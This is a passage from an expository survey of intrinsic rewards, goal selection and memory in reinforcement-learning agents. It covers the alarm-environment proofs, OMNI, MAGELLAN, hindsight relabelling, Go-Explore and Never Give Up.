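where p(z) is the probability of drawing the skill and q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator gives it in state s. With two equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the discriminator can only guess and 1 bit if it is certain and correct. The agent also gets a bonus for acting randomly. This pushes the skills apart, because a skill with erratic actions stays recognisable only if it keeps well away from the others. Without any task reward, a simulated running robot learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. Eysenbach and colleagues note that DIAYN can count as empowerment for an agent whose actions are whole skills, and they expected the skills together to explore much of the environment.

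### Comparing what two policies could learn

A trained agent may explore badly because of its reward or its training. To study the reward alone, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) assume in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that the agent has found the best possible policy for its reward, and ask how much evidence that policy collects.

This requires a measure of exploration that does not depend on any of the rewards. A "world" is one way the environment might respond to actions, and the agent does not know which world it is in. Running a policy produces a history of actions and observations. One policy explores at least as well as another if a fixed procedure can turn its history into a substitute for the history the other would have collected from the same starting point. The procedure may use random numbers, and the first policy may run for longer. But the procedure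 cannot depend on which world the agent is in, and in every possible world the substitute must have the same probability distribution as the other policy's history. If no such procedure exists in the other direction, the first policy strictly dominates the second.

The error of a substitute is

error = min over procedures of (max over worlds of D)

where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the substitute and the real history give to any event. It ranges from 0 for a perfect substitute to 1. The error also has a practical meaning. If a decision pays between 0 and 1, someone who works from the substitute loses at most this much of the best expected payoff.

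The measure therefore concerns counterfactual information, meaning what the agent can learn from its experience about things it did not do. An agent can do well on it without observing much, provided it can infer what it has not observed.

### The alarm environment

A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent must choose one of two modes when it starts the machine and cannot switch later. In inspection mode, the first observation reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. In play mode, the agent does not learn this at the start, but the display stays on. The agent's button press determines which of two digits appears, and the digit's colour is chosen at random from two. The display follows the same rule in every world, and the agent knows the rule from the start, so playing with the display teaches it nothing. In both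 modes, display observations alternate with alarm observations, which show whether the alarm is ringing.

An agent that inspected can simulate anything a playing agent would have seen. To do this, it chooses buttons by the playing agent's rule, tosses a coin for each colour and copies the alarm observations from its own history.

A playing agent cannot reliably predict from silence whether the alarm will ever ring. Suppose it has made a thousand alarm observations and heard nothing. Its history would be the same whether the alarm was never going to ring or was going to ring at the next observation. Any procedure it uses must therefore answer "it will ring" with the same probability, p, in both cases. The error is p if the alarm never rings and 1 − p if it does, so the larger of the two is at least 1/2. A coin toss achieves exactly 1/2. Waiting longer does not help, because the alarm could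 always ring later still. For an agent that inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2.

This standard is strict because only the worst world counts. For the rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs, Viteri and colleagues assume a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first alarm observation, 1/8 at the second, and so on. After ten silent alarm observations, a playing agent can be about 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring. But it will still be wrong in the worlds where the alarm rings later, whereas an inspecting agent has the right answer immediately in all of them.

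### Why the best policies skip inspection

A blank display and a silent alarm produce the same observation in this environment, so an inspecting agent gets that observation almost every time and its count bonus soon becomes small. The playing agent divides its observations between more categories, so its bonus shrinks more slowly. If the bonus is 1/√N, an inspecting agent can collect only about 20 in total over 100 observations, while an agent that keeps pressing the button for the second digit collects about 30. Viteri and colleagues proved that for any run of 64 or more observations, every policy with the highest total bonus skips inspection.

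Their surprise reward is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. The agent makes the best possible forecasts, so it gets this reward only for what it could not have predicted. The expected rewards, in bits, are:

| Observation | Inspection | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 |
| First display | 0 | 1 |
| First alarm | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Second display | 0 | 1 |
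| Second alarm | 0.25 | 0.49 |

At startup the two modes earn the same reward. Inspection gives one of two equally likely answers in one of two random colours, and play gives one of four random results. Each later display is worth 1 bit in play mode because its colour is random, which is the noisy TV problem again. Inspecting also reduces the reward from later alarm observations, because half the time the agent learns that the alarm will never ring, so silence no longer surprises it. Play earns more for every discount factor below 1, and a similar reward based on squared probabilities gives the same result.

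An agent maximising empowerment makes the same choice for a different reason. In play mode it controls which digit appears, which contributes 1 bit at every display observation. The random colour and the alarm observations contribute nothing because the agent cannot influence them. A playing agent therefore averages half a bit per observation, while an inspecting agent averages zero. These averages are the same however many actions ahead empowerment is calculated. The agent keeps its control over the display even though it already knows exactly what the buttons do.

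Viteri and colleagues tested state-visitation entropy in a separate example with three states. From the starting state, one action leads to whichever of the other two states matches a hidden bit, and another chooses between them by coin toss. The agent then stays where it lands. In any given world, the first action always leads to the same state, while the coin toss spreads visits over both states across repeated runs. With γ at 0.9, the coin toss scores 1.37 bits and the first action, which reveals the hidden bit, scores 0.47. The policy that maximises entropy therefore always tosses the coin and learns nothing about the hidden bit, so its error is 1/2.

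The DIAYN example has two skills and three actions. One action reads a hidden bit, and the other two lead to separate states unrelated to it. If each skill takes a different one of these two actions, the discriminator can always identify the skill, and the agent gets the highest possible score without ever reading the bit. One skill could read the bit instead, but if both did, the discriminator could no longer tell them apart. The agent therefore reads the bit in at most half its runs, which leaves an error between 1/4 and 1/2. In another small example, the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards variety in both actions and their results, does slightly worse than DIAYN's best case. Its best policy reads the bit a third of the time and has an error of 1/3.

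### Rewards for changes in belief

An agent can also earn reward for changes in its beliefs about which world it is in. Information gain measures the fall in uncertainty. The Brier reward adds up the squared changes in the worlds' probabilities, the absolute reward adds up the sizes of those changes, and the Hellinger reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. With any discount factor below 1, all four rewards lead the agent to inspect the alarm.

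They differ when the agent can learn in stages. In another example there are sixteen equally likely worlds, each corresponding to a string of four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three bits, one after another, and never reveals the fourth. The undiscounted totals are:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
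| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

The absolute reward can be higher when the agent learns less. When the agent learns the first bit, eight probabilities double from 1/16 to 1/8 and the other eight fall to zero, so the sixteen changes of 1/16 add up to a reward of 1. The second and third bits also give a reward of 1 each, for a total of 3 before discounting. Learning everything at once raises one probability by 15/16 and lowers the other fifteen by 1/16 each, for a total of 1.88. No single update can give more than 2, so the agent gets more reward by spreading its learning over several updates. Under both the Hellinger and absolute rewards, learning the three bits gives the higher return at any discount factor of 0.9 or above, and the agent is left with an error of 1/2 because it can only guess the fourth.

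Information gain avoids this because its expected rewards add up to the total fall in uncertainty, however many steps the agent takes. The expected total of the Brier rewards also depends only on the agent's beliefs at the beginning and end. Viteri and colleagues proved that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a probability above zero, strictly better exploration always increases the undiscounted total of either reward.

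With infinitely many worlds, as in the alarm environment, the undiscounted totals can tie. An agent that only waits becomes almost certain whether the alarm will ring, so it eventually collects the same 2 bits as one that inspects. A discount factor below 1 breaks the tie because inspection brings the information sooner.

Compression progress, which Schmidhuber proposed as a measure of learning, rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of its history. Viteri and colleagues considered a machine with two buttons. One reveals a hidden bit about the world and the other reveals a coin toss, and the machine then repeats the result forever. Both buttons produce a row of identical digits, so the histories alone do not show which button is informative. For any fixed compression method, there is at least one way to wire the buttons so that a policy that presses the coin-toss button can earn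 the highest possible score. Whether this still happens if the compressor is given the set of possible worlds is an open question.

A score can be built from the sum of a policy's errors over an infinite list of possible experiments so that it always rises when exploration strictly improves, but no algorithm can calculate it for every policy. A finite version, tested on 22 small sets of worlds with three actions per policy, gave a lower worst error than the Brier reward in 18 cases and a higher one in two. In an earlier benchmark, a different version had no wins, five ties and five losses against the Brier reward, so the practical advantage is uncertain.

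### What the proofs mean for trained agents

These proofs describe perfect policies in environments that Viteri and colleagues designed to separate reward from learning. The alarm environment depends on an irreversible choice and a sensor that reports something about the entire future. An agent in training would usually restart many times and sometimes try inspection, so its training history could contain evidence that its final policy no longer collects. The proofs also use exact formulas for the count bonus and DIAYN, whereas real agents use learned approximations. AI systems contributed to much of the work, including the proofs. The paper supplies versions of the proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but Lean cannot confirm that a formula matches the published method it represents.

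Results from experiments with trained agents are more mixed. Keller and colleagues found that many rewards for entropy or competence worked no better than random exploration when agents learned *Craftax* from images. Plain prediction error did very well, even though surprise failed in the alarm environment. Surprise can be a good guide when the agent can learn from most of what surprises it.

An intrinsic reward is therefore a stand-in for learning about the world. The designer wants the agent to learn and rewards it for rare observations, surprise or control, which often accompany learning. In the alarm environment they don't accompany learning, and the agent gets the most reward by playing with a display it already understands. This is reward misspecification, but here the designer wants the agent to learn rather than to reach the maze exit. Information gain is closer to what the designer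 wants, but it covers only the possible worlds the designer included in the agent's beliefs. How to check that these match the real environment is an open problem.

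## How agents generate and choose their own goals

An agent can follow a curiosity reward without representing any goal. The skill labels in DIAYN work as goals, but the agent draws them at random, regardless of which need more practice. Many autotelic agents use a record of what they can and cannot yet achieve to choose which goals to practise.

### The autotelic loop

Colas and colleagues describe the training of an autotelic agent as a loop. In the six-by-six maze, one pass through the loop might go like this:

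1. The agent observes its starting square.
2. The goal selector picks a goal, such as column 2, row 3, and passes the coordinates to the policy.
3. The policy chooses moves until the attempt ends, and the agent stores them in memory.
4. An internal reward function checks whether the agent reached that square.
5. The agent uses the stored moves and their rewards to improve its policy. It may also update the goal selector, the internal reward function and the way it describes goals.

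This works even if nobody puts a reward in the maze. The agent can also score its stored moves against goals it was not pursuing when it made them, a technique called hindsight relabelling.

Besides a policy for reaching goals, an agent that learns every part of the process itself must learn four things. It needs a compact way to describe each goal, a way to tell which descriptions are valid (a goal in column 9 is invalid here because this maze has no column 9), an internal reward function that recognises success, and a selector that chooses goals to make good use of practice time. These parts depend on each other. If the internal reward function wrongly counts a neighbouring square as a success, the policy learns to go there, and the selector then chooses goals using a false record of what the agent can do.

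Engineers usually supply several of these parts. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if engineers fixed everything else. Whether a system counts as autotelic can therefore depend on where an observer draws the boundary of the agent. Agent57, an Atari-playing system, has a mechanism that picks a balance between the game score and intrinsic reward at the start of each training episode. Its designers did not describe this balance as a goal, but Colas and colleagues point out that anyone who treats it as one, and treats the mechanism as part of the agent, can call Agent57 autotelic.

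### Target states, learned features, language and programs

The simplest goal is a target state, such as a square in a maze or a position for a block. The internal reward function then only has to measure a distance:

r = 1 if D(φ(s), z) < ε, and 0 otherwise

Here φ(s) describes the current state, z is the target, D is the distance between them and ε is the tolerance. Engineers can write this function in a line of code, but a target state often specifies too much. Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, trained an agent to drive a car up a steep hill. The task allowed the car to arrive at any speed, but each goal was a complete observation, so it specified a speed as well as a position. Images have the same problem. A picture of a garden includes the colour of the sky, which the agent cannot change and which is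 irrelevant to whether it has reached the garden. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, use this example to argue for more abstract goals.

An agent that sees images can learn the features that describe its goals. It usually trains a generative model to compress the images it has seen, draws goals from that model and measures distance between the compressed versions. This distance can be misleading, since two squares on either side of a wall look close but can be many moves apart. Some agents therefore learn a distance that reflects the number of steps between states. Colas and colleagues note a more basic limitation in that the goals stay within the range of what the agent has already encountered.

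Goals expressed in language can go beyond that range. "Grow any blue object" covers many different final states, and an agent can recombine familiar words into a goal it has never seen. An agent called IMAGINE did this in 2020, and Colas and colleagues report that it explored more and generalised better as a result. Judging success is difficult because the agent needs to know which situations make a sentence true, and it must either learn this from examples or get the answer from the environment. Language also makes it easy to describe impossible goals.

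A program can both describe a goal and test whether it has been met. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) defines a goal as a function that scores a record of the whole attempt. This function can express goals that no single state captures, such as making a ball follow a moving target while keeping it away from the walls and using little energy. A program can still test for the goal incorrectly. In a simulated kitchen used in *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-4 proposed the task "Slice the potato with the knife" and wrote code to check it. The code requires the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, then the potato to be sliced, but it does not check that the agent used the knife. Reward can therefore be misspecified even when the agent's own system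 writes the reward function.

### Three rules for selecting a goal

Some goals are too easy to teach the agent anything, some are impossible, and others become possible only after it has learned something else. Selecting goals at random wastes practice on all of these, so designers give each goal a weight. Three common rules are:

novelty: w = 1/(v + 0.01)ⁿ

intermediate difficulty: w = 1/(|p − p*| + 0.01)ⁿ

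absolute learning progress: w = |p_now − p_before|

In these formulas v is the share of its steps that the agent has spent at the goal, p is its success rate, p* is the success rate the designer wants it to practise at, and n controls how strongly the rule favours the best candidates. The first two are the versions used by Åström and colleagues. Agents usually make some of their choices at random, so that no goal disappears entirely. If this applies to 20% of choices, the probability of selecting a goal is

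P = 0.8 × (w / total of all weights) + 0.2 / (number of goals)

Suppose an agent has three goals. Between two tests, its success rate stays at 0.95 on goal A, rises from 0.30 to 0.50 on goal B and stays at 0 on goal C. Only B shows learning progress, so the agent chooses it with probability 0.8 + 0.2/3, or 87%. For comparison, suppose the agent has spent 10% of its steps at A, 5% at B and none at C, and let p* = 0.5 and n = 1.

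| Rule | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 12% | 17% | 70% |
| Intermediate difficulty | 8% | 83% | 8% |
| Learning progress | 7% | 87% | 7% |

Under the novelty rule, the agent pursues C most of the time. This is a good choice if C is possible but undiscovered. If C is impossible, the agent wastes most of its attempts. Under the other two rules, it favours B.

Now suppose success on A falls from 0.95 to 0.75, perhaps because training on B has interfered with it, while success on B rises by another 0.20. The rule uses the absolute value of the change, so A and B now have equal weights and the agent selects each 47% of the time. The agent therefore practises A more when it starts to forget it. If the rule counted only improvements, A would still get 7% of the practice.

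The difficulty and progress rules differ when success depends on luck. In the game *Frozen Lake*, the ice is so slippery that the agent moves in its intended direction only a third of the time. Even the best policy reaches some squares in only about half its attempts. Åström and colleagues found that the difficulty rule kept selecting these squares after the agent had nothing left to learn about them. It also did worse than the other rules they tried. The progress rule avoids this problem in principle, because a success rate that stays at 0.5 shows no progress.

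In practice the agent has to estimate its success rates. If it bases each estimate on 20 attempts at such a goal, consecutive estimates differ by about 0.13 on average through chance alone. These errors do not cancel out because the agent takes the absolute value of each difference, so the goal appears to offer more than half as much progress as B. Designers reduce the problem by averaging over more attempts, but this makes the agent slower to notice real changes.

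*Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) uses learning progress to choose which DIAYN skill an agent practises. DIAYN itself selects skills at random, because an earlier method that learned which skills to select ended up practising only a handful. The agent measures how much the discriminator's errors have fallen, averaged over all the skills, and credits the improvement to the skill it was practising. In a test with 20 skills on a simulated running robot, the skills became distinguishable earlier than with random selection, and the agent kept practising a wide range of them. The evidence for faster learning is a visual comparison of plots from this one environment, and both methods eventually learned distinguishable skills.

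### From robots to large sets of language goals

From 2007, some researchers measured learning progress in competence instead of prediction, so that a robot would practise whichever goals it was getting better at. In a well-known later example, Forestier and colleagues gave a humanoid robot a separate set of goals for each object around it, including some distractors. The goals specified how the object should move, sound or light up over time. The robot learned to use one tool to operate another without anyone setting that as its target. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) puts the training time for tool use in this line of work at a few dozen hours.

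A robot can track its progress on each of a few objects, but this becomes impossible when the goals are sentences. Gaven and colleagues built a text-based world called Little-Zoo, in which an agent can pick up objects, grow plants and raise herbivores and carnivores. A goal combines an instruction with a particular set of objects, which gives about 20 million goals, most of them impossible. For example, the agent cannot raise a lion if there is no water for the plants that come earlier in the chain. The main experiment used 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and only about 25 (0.1%) involved carnivores. The agent had 500,000 attempts, an average of 20 per goal, which is too few to measure progress on each goal separately.

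MAGELLAN estimates progress by generalising between goals. The agent is a small language model with 248 million parameters. A second copy of the model reads a goal and predicts the probability, C, that the agent will achieve it. The system also keeps earlier versions of this predictor, so it can calculate

progress on g = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

for any goal g, including one the agent has never attempted. When the agent learns to grow one plant, the predictor also raises its estimates for similar plants. The agent selects goals in proportion to this progress, and the share of random choices falls from 100% to 20% during training.

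Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with random goal selection and two other ways of measuring progress, training eight agents with each method. One of these measures kept a separate record for every goal, and the other averaged over groups of goals that the researchers had defined. Of the three methods without these groups, only MAGELLAN reached at least 90% success in every category. Agents using the groups learned faster, but the researchers had put all the impossible goals in one group, so these agents could discard them together. On goals the agents had not practised, MAGELLAN's prediction error was 0.11 on average and 0.30 for carnivores. The group-based method's average error was 0.09.

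Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals at several points in training. When the agent was partway through learning to raise carnivores, MAGELLAN identified similar goals in the new set and continued with them. When the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN's estimates gave it no advantage. They advise against extending their results to real-world learning, because they used a small model in a closely controlled environment.

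### Progress before the first success

Learning progress, measured as the change in success rate, stays at zero until the agent starts to succeed. Goal C, with a success rate of 0 at both tests, could be impossible, or the agent could be one attempt away from achieving it. Similarly, someone trying combinations on a lock keeps failing until they find the right one, even though each failure leaves fewer combinations to try.

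Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people take this hidden progress into account. In an online game, 175 participants played alchemists. In each of 144 rounds they chose one of six potions to make, guessed its ingredients in order and learned whether they were right. Each potion had a fixed recipe. The researchers defined a quantity that they call latent learning progress:

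L = 1 − (different sequences tried / possible sequences)

Despite its name, L measures how much of the search remains, so it falls as the participant gets closer to the answer. A potion with two ingredients had 12 possible sequences, and one with four had 24. After six different wrong guesses at a two-ingredient potion, L is 0.5, while ordinary learning progress is still zero. L drops to 0 once the participant finds the recipe.

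The researchers then fitted several models to the participants' choices. A model that combined past success with L received a share of 0.63 in explaining them, compared with 0.12 for one that combined past success with ordinary learning progress. A model that also allowed for relationships between recipes received 0.22. On average, people favoured potions that they were still failing to make but for which they had few sequences left to try. They also chose the harder, four-ingredient potions more often than the easier ones.

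The game suited this measure because it had few sequences, its feedback was always reliable, and the researchers had designed it to separate the two kinds of progress. The participants were all university students. In a less controlled environment, an agent would rarely know how many possibilities remain, and Molinaro and colleagues say their measure needs a more general definition before autotelic agents can use it. At the time, they knew of no artificial agent that selected goals this way.

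### Asking a language model what is interesting

An agent that chooses goals by learning progress can also spend much of its time on trivial ones. Suppose it has ten goals, which are to collect one piece of wood, two pieces, and so on up to ten. If it improves at the same rate on all of them, it will spend 90% of its practice on the nine variations of the first goal.

OMNI asks a language model which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. It then multiplies the weight of each task:

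w = (weight from learning progress) × m

where m is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one. If the model marks the nine variations as boring, they get about 0.9% of the practice between them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Crafter*, a simple game similar to *Minecraft*, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also used *BabyAI*, a grid world with 1,364 tasks. The simulated kitchen had an unlimited number of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones during training and wrote the code to check them. The table shows the median number of tasks the agent learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned when the agent's success rate reached 20%, or 60% in the kitchen.

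| Selection method | *Crafter*, interesting and boring (of 105) | *Crafter*, interesting only (of 15) | *BabyAI* | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

OMNI learned more tasks even when boring tasks were included in the count. But the researchers had decided in advance which *Crafter* tasks were boring, and most of these repeated an interesting task with a larger number. The result therefore shows that GPT-3, which OMNI used in *Crafter*, could recognise near-copies and agree with the researchers' judgement. A version that used the researchers' own labels did about equally well. In the kitchen environment, the other two methods worked from randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard, so part of OMNI's lead came from GPT-4 suggesting tasks the agent could learn.

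*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) goes further and has a model write the code for each new task's environment. A language model then compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is different enough to be interesting. Zhang and colleagues expect any such judge to develop faults once a system optimises against it. A task generator trained to maximise the judge's ratings might learn to produce highly rated tasks that people find dull. They suggest using human feedback to keep correcting the judge.

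### Who decides what the goals can be

One objection is that these agents choose only among goals that someone else has made available. An engineer who defines a goal as a position for a block has already decided that blocks matter, and the agent decides only which position to practise next. Colas and colleagues accept that agents restricted to a pre-defined set of goals do not solve the full problem. Molinaro's participants also chose from a fixed set of goals, whereas people often invent their own.

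Åström and colleagues tried to avoid as many of these decisions as possible. Their software takes an ordinary reinforcement learning environment, ignores its rewards and lets the agent choose any possible observation as a goal. In *Cliff Walking*, a grid of 48 squares, eight agents trained with each selection rule found the best route slightly sooner than agents trained on the task reward. In *Frozen Lake*, the agents that chose their own goals took two to three times as long to reach a similar score. On the steep hill, they reached the top only occasionally, while agents trained on the task reward reached it in two of eight runs. Average success across goals rose steadily, but success on any single goal fluctuated widely, which is a drawback for a designer who cares about one particular goal.

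Designers still decided what the agent observes and how close it has to come to a target. The table shows how these choices vary between systems.

| System | Possible goals | Test of success | Choice of the next goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot of Forestier and colleagues | Movements, sounds and lights of objects selected by the researchers | Distance from a target | Learning progress |
| MAGELLAN | Instructions and objects defined by the researchers | Rules of Little-Zoo | Predicted learning progress |
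| Agents of Åström and colleagues | Any possible observation | Exact match or distance | Random choice, novelty or difficulty |
| OMNI in the kitchen | Tasks proposed by GPT-4 | Code written by GPT-4 | Learning progress |

Of these systems, OMNI gives its designers the least direct control over individual goals, but GPT-4's judgements of which tasks are interesting still derive from human writing and from a prompt that asks for "interestingly different" ones. None of these systems generates goals without human influence, and it is hard to see how one could.

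The objection is therefore right about where the goals come from, but selection still affects what an agent learns. In Little-Zoo, agents with the same 25,000 goals and the same number of attempts learned different skills depending on how they selected goals. Forestier and colleagues wanted agents to learn to control one particular object. Agents that could practise with every object learned to control it far more efficiently than agents that practised only with that one, because what they learned from the other objects helped them.

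## How memory guides the choice of goals

To choose goals based on past experience, an agent needs a record of that experience. The record can supply candidate goals that are known to be reachable, such as squares the agent has already visited. The agent can also use it to check whether a situation is new and to reuse techniques instead of rediscovering them. Researchers have built memories from single moves, saved game positions and written notes, but not every kind serves all three purposes.

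### Storing a failure as a success

Almost every attempt by the coin-tossing agent in the maze fails, but each failure shows how to reach the dead end where the agent stopped. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) turned this observation into the standard form of hindsight relabelling. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The player can still learn from the shot, because it would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

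The agent stores every move in memory together with the goal it was pursuing and the reward it received. It then stores a copy of each move, replacing the goal with the place where the attempt ended and recalculating the reward. Suppose the agent aims for the exit and ends up in the dead end at column 2, row 3. The original record contains no reward. In the copy, the goal is column 2, row 3, and the last move earns a reward of 1. The copy is valid because the goal affects which moves the agent chooses but not what those moves do. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from moves chosen while pursuing a different goal.

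Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a puzzle with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent must match a random target pattern with no hint that it is getting closer. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits (8,192 possible patterns). With relabelling, the same algorithm solved it with 50 bits (more than a quadrillion patterns). A curiosity bonus would not have solved the larger puzzles, because the agent already sees plenty of new patterns and could never visit them all.

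They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. Without relabelling, the arm learned none of these tasks. Adding a count-based curiosity bonus led to some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling, the arm learned all three almost perfectly, although half the training attempts at picking up the box started with the box already in its grip. Rewarding the arm for moving the object closer to the target failed on every task, and some agents trained this way learned not to touch the box at all.

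Results also depend on how the substitute goals are chosen. The best method used four or eight states that the arm reached later in the same attempt, and was the only one that came close to solving the sliding task. Choosing goals at random from all of training worked worst. The substitute goals get harder without the designer planning it, because a more capable agent ends its attempts in places that are harder to reach.

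Relabelling can make chance successes look like the result of an agent's skill. Suppose pressing a button shows heads or tails at random, and the agent's goal is one of the two. Half the original records are successes, but every relabelled copy is a success, because the agent stores a result of heads as a success at getting heads. If the agent stores one relabelled copy of each attempt, 75% of the records in its memory will be successes, even though it cannot control the result.

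*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) still describes this as the most common form of relabelling, and says it assumes that success is binary and that a function can identify the one goal each state achieves. Identifying that goal is easy when goals are positions but harder when they are sentences, because one state can make many sentences true. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless applies the idea to robots that follow written instructions. When a robot fails at a task it cannot yet do, the method relabels the attempt with a task the robot did accomplish and trains on that, so that the progress carries over to the original task.

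Hindsight relabelling changes what the agent learns from an attempt but does not determine what it tries next. In the robot experiments, the targets were random positions within a range the researchers had set.

### Go-Explore returns to remembered places

An agent can also use its memory to decide where to go. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) argues that agents with curiosity rewards fail on hard games because of two problems it calls detachment and derailment. Detachment means that the agent loses track of promising places, for example because the bonus there has faded. Derailment means that the agent fails to get back to a promising place because it takes exploratory actions on the way.

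Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places the agent has visited and repeats a simple loop:

1. Choose a remembered place from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, in the Atari games with up to 100 random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive. If the agent has found a better route to a known place, replace the old one.

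If the agent in the maze always returns to the furthest fork it has reached and tosses a coin from there, it needs 11 attempts on average to find the exit instead of 1,024. An earlier version, *Go-Explore* (2019), calls the remembered places "stepping stones".

A game has too many distinct images to store, so Go-Explore shrinks each one to a coarse greyscale version and treats images that then look the same as one place, or cell. Its main version returns to a cell by loading a saved state of the game. The resulting sequences of actions work only if the game responds in exactly the same way each time, so the researchers used them as demonstrations to train a policy that could cope when the game sometimes repeated the policy's previous action.

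On *Montezuma's Revenge*, these policies scored 43,791 on average, compared with a previous best of 11,618. On *Pitfall!*, where earlier agents had scored nothing under the same rules, they scored 6,954, slightly more than the average human. When the researchers defined cells by room, position, level and keys held, the average on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose to about 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. With this definition, the archive stores the same position with different keys as different places, which matters because the curious agents of 2018 rarely saved keys for later doors.

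Most agents outside a simulator cannot reload a saved position. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore also trained a goal-conditioned policy to travel back to the chosen cell, which makes each archived cell a goal in the sense used earlier. With the same hand-picked information about rooms and keys, this version averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. After reaching a cell, the agent could also explore with the policy instead of random actions, which eventually led it to discover more than four times as many new cells.

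A simulated robot task gives a more direct comparison with curiosity rewards. The robot received a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore found ways to do this for all four shelves. An agent with a count-based bonus and the same description of cells never received the task reward, even with 50 times as much experience. It did not learn to grasp the object reliably, so it could not reach most of the useful cells. However, Go-Explore could reload saved states in this test, so the comparison does not isolate the value of remembering places.

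### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

A novelty bonus that fades for good gives the agent no reason to go back to a familiar room, even if the room has a door it has never tried. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, addressed this with two memories that work at different speeds. Their intrinsic reward is a product:

r_int = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

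The first factor depends on a memory that the agent empties at the start of every episode (one attempt or game). The factor is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in similar states during the current episode. The agent estimates n by comparing the action-related features of the current state with those of its nearest neighbours in memory.

The second factor measures novelty over the agent's whole life. It uses the prediction error of random network distillation, scaled so that α is 1 for an average error and rises by 1 for each standard deviation above average. The formula keeps the multiplier between 1 and 5. If the episodic part is exactly 1/√n, with n including the current visit, the rewards might be:

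| Situation | Episodic part | α | Multiplier | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar room, first visit this episode | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Familiar room, fourth visit this episode | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar room, first visit | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extremely unfamiliar room, first visit | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Because the lower limit is 1, the agent still earns a reward once per episode for entering a room it has seen a thousand times. It therefore keeps passing through familiar places and can find what it missed there.

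The drawback is that the agent's curiosity never turns off on its own. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained one network to act under a range of weights β for the intrinsic reward, including β = 0. With β = 0, the network learns to pursue only the game score, using experience gathered under the exploratory settings. The designer can then turn off the exploratory behaviour by selecting β = 0.

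In Atari's hard exploration games, the agent performed twice as well as the system it was built on. It averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-picked features. Ecoffet and colleagues left that score out of their comparison because the agent had played an easier version of the game, which never randomly repeated the agent's actions.

Never Give Up uses its memory to measure how new a place is, and gives the agent more reward for reaching newer places. Unlike Go-Explore, it does not pick a specific place and send the agent there.

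### Language models that write their own notes

A language model can keep its memory as text by writing down what it did, what it learned and what it might try next, then reading the notes when it starts again. Its weights stay the same, so anything it carries into the next session has to be in the notes.

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built a simple version with Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters. The agent could list, read and write files and run code. At the start of each run, the system prompted it to propose a task, taking its long-term memory into account. The instructions also encouraged it to be curious about its surroundings. The agent then attempted the task and saved a summary.

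The agent solved its own tasks well but chose them poorly. Over several runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for checking square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data. The agent did not look through its files unless encouraged to explore, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly.

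The agent's notes directly affected what it did next. If it didn't record that it had finished a task, or saved the result without saying what the task was, it often proposed the same task again. It produced the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. Users could also steer it towards more novel tasks, but it didn't save their advice, so the effect soon disappeared. These are qualitative observations of one small model, with no scores or comparison group.

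### Thirteen agents on an island

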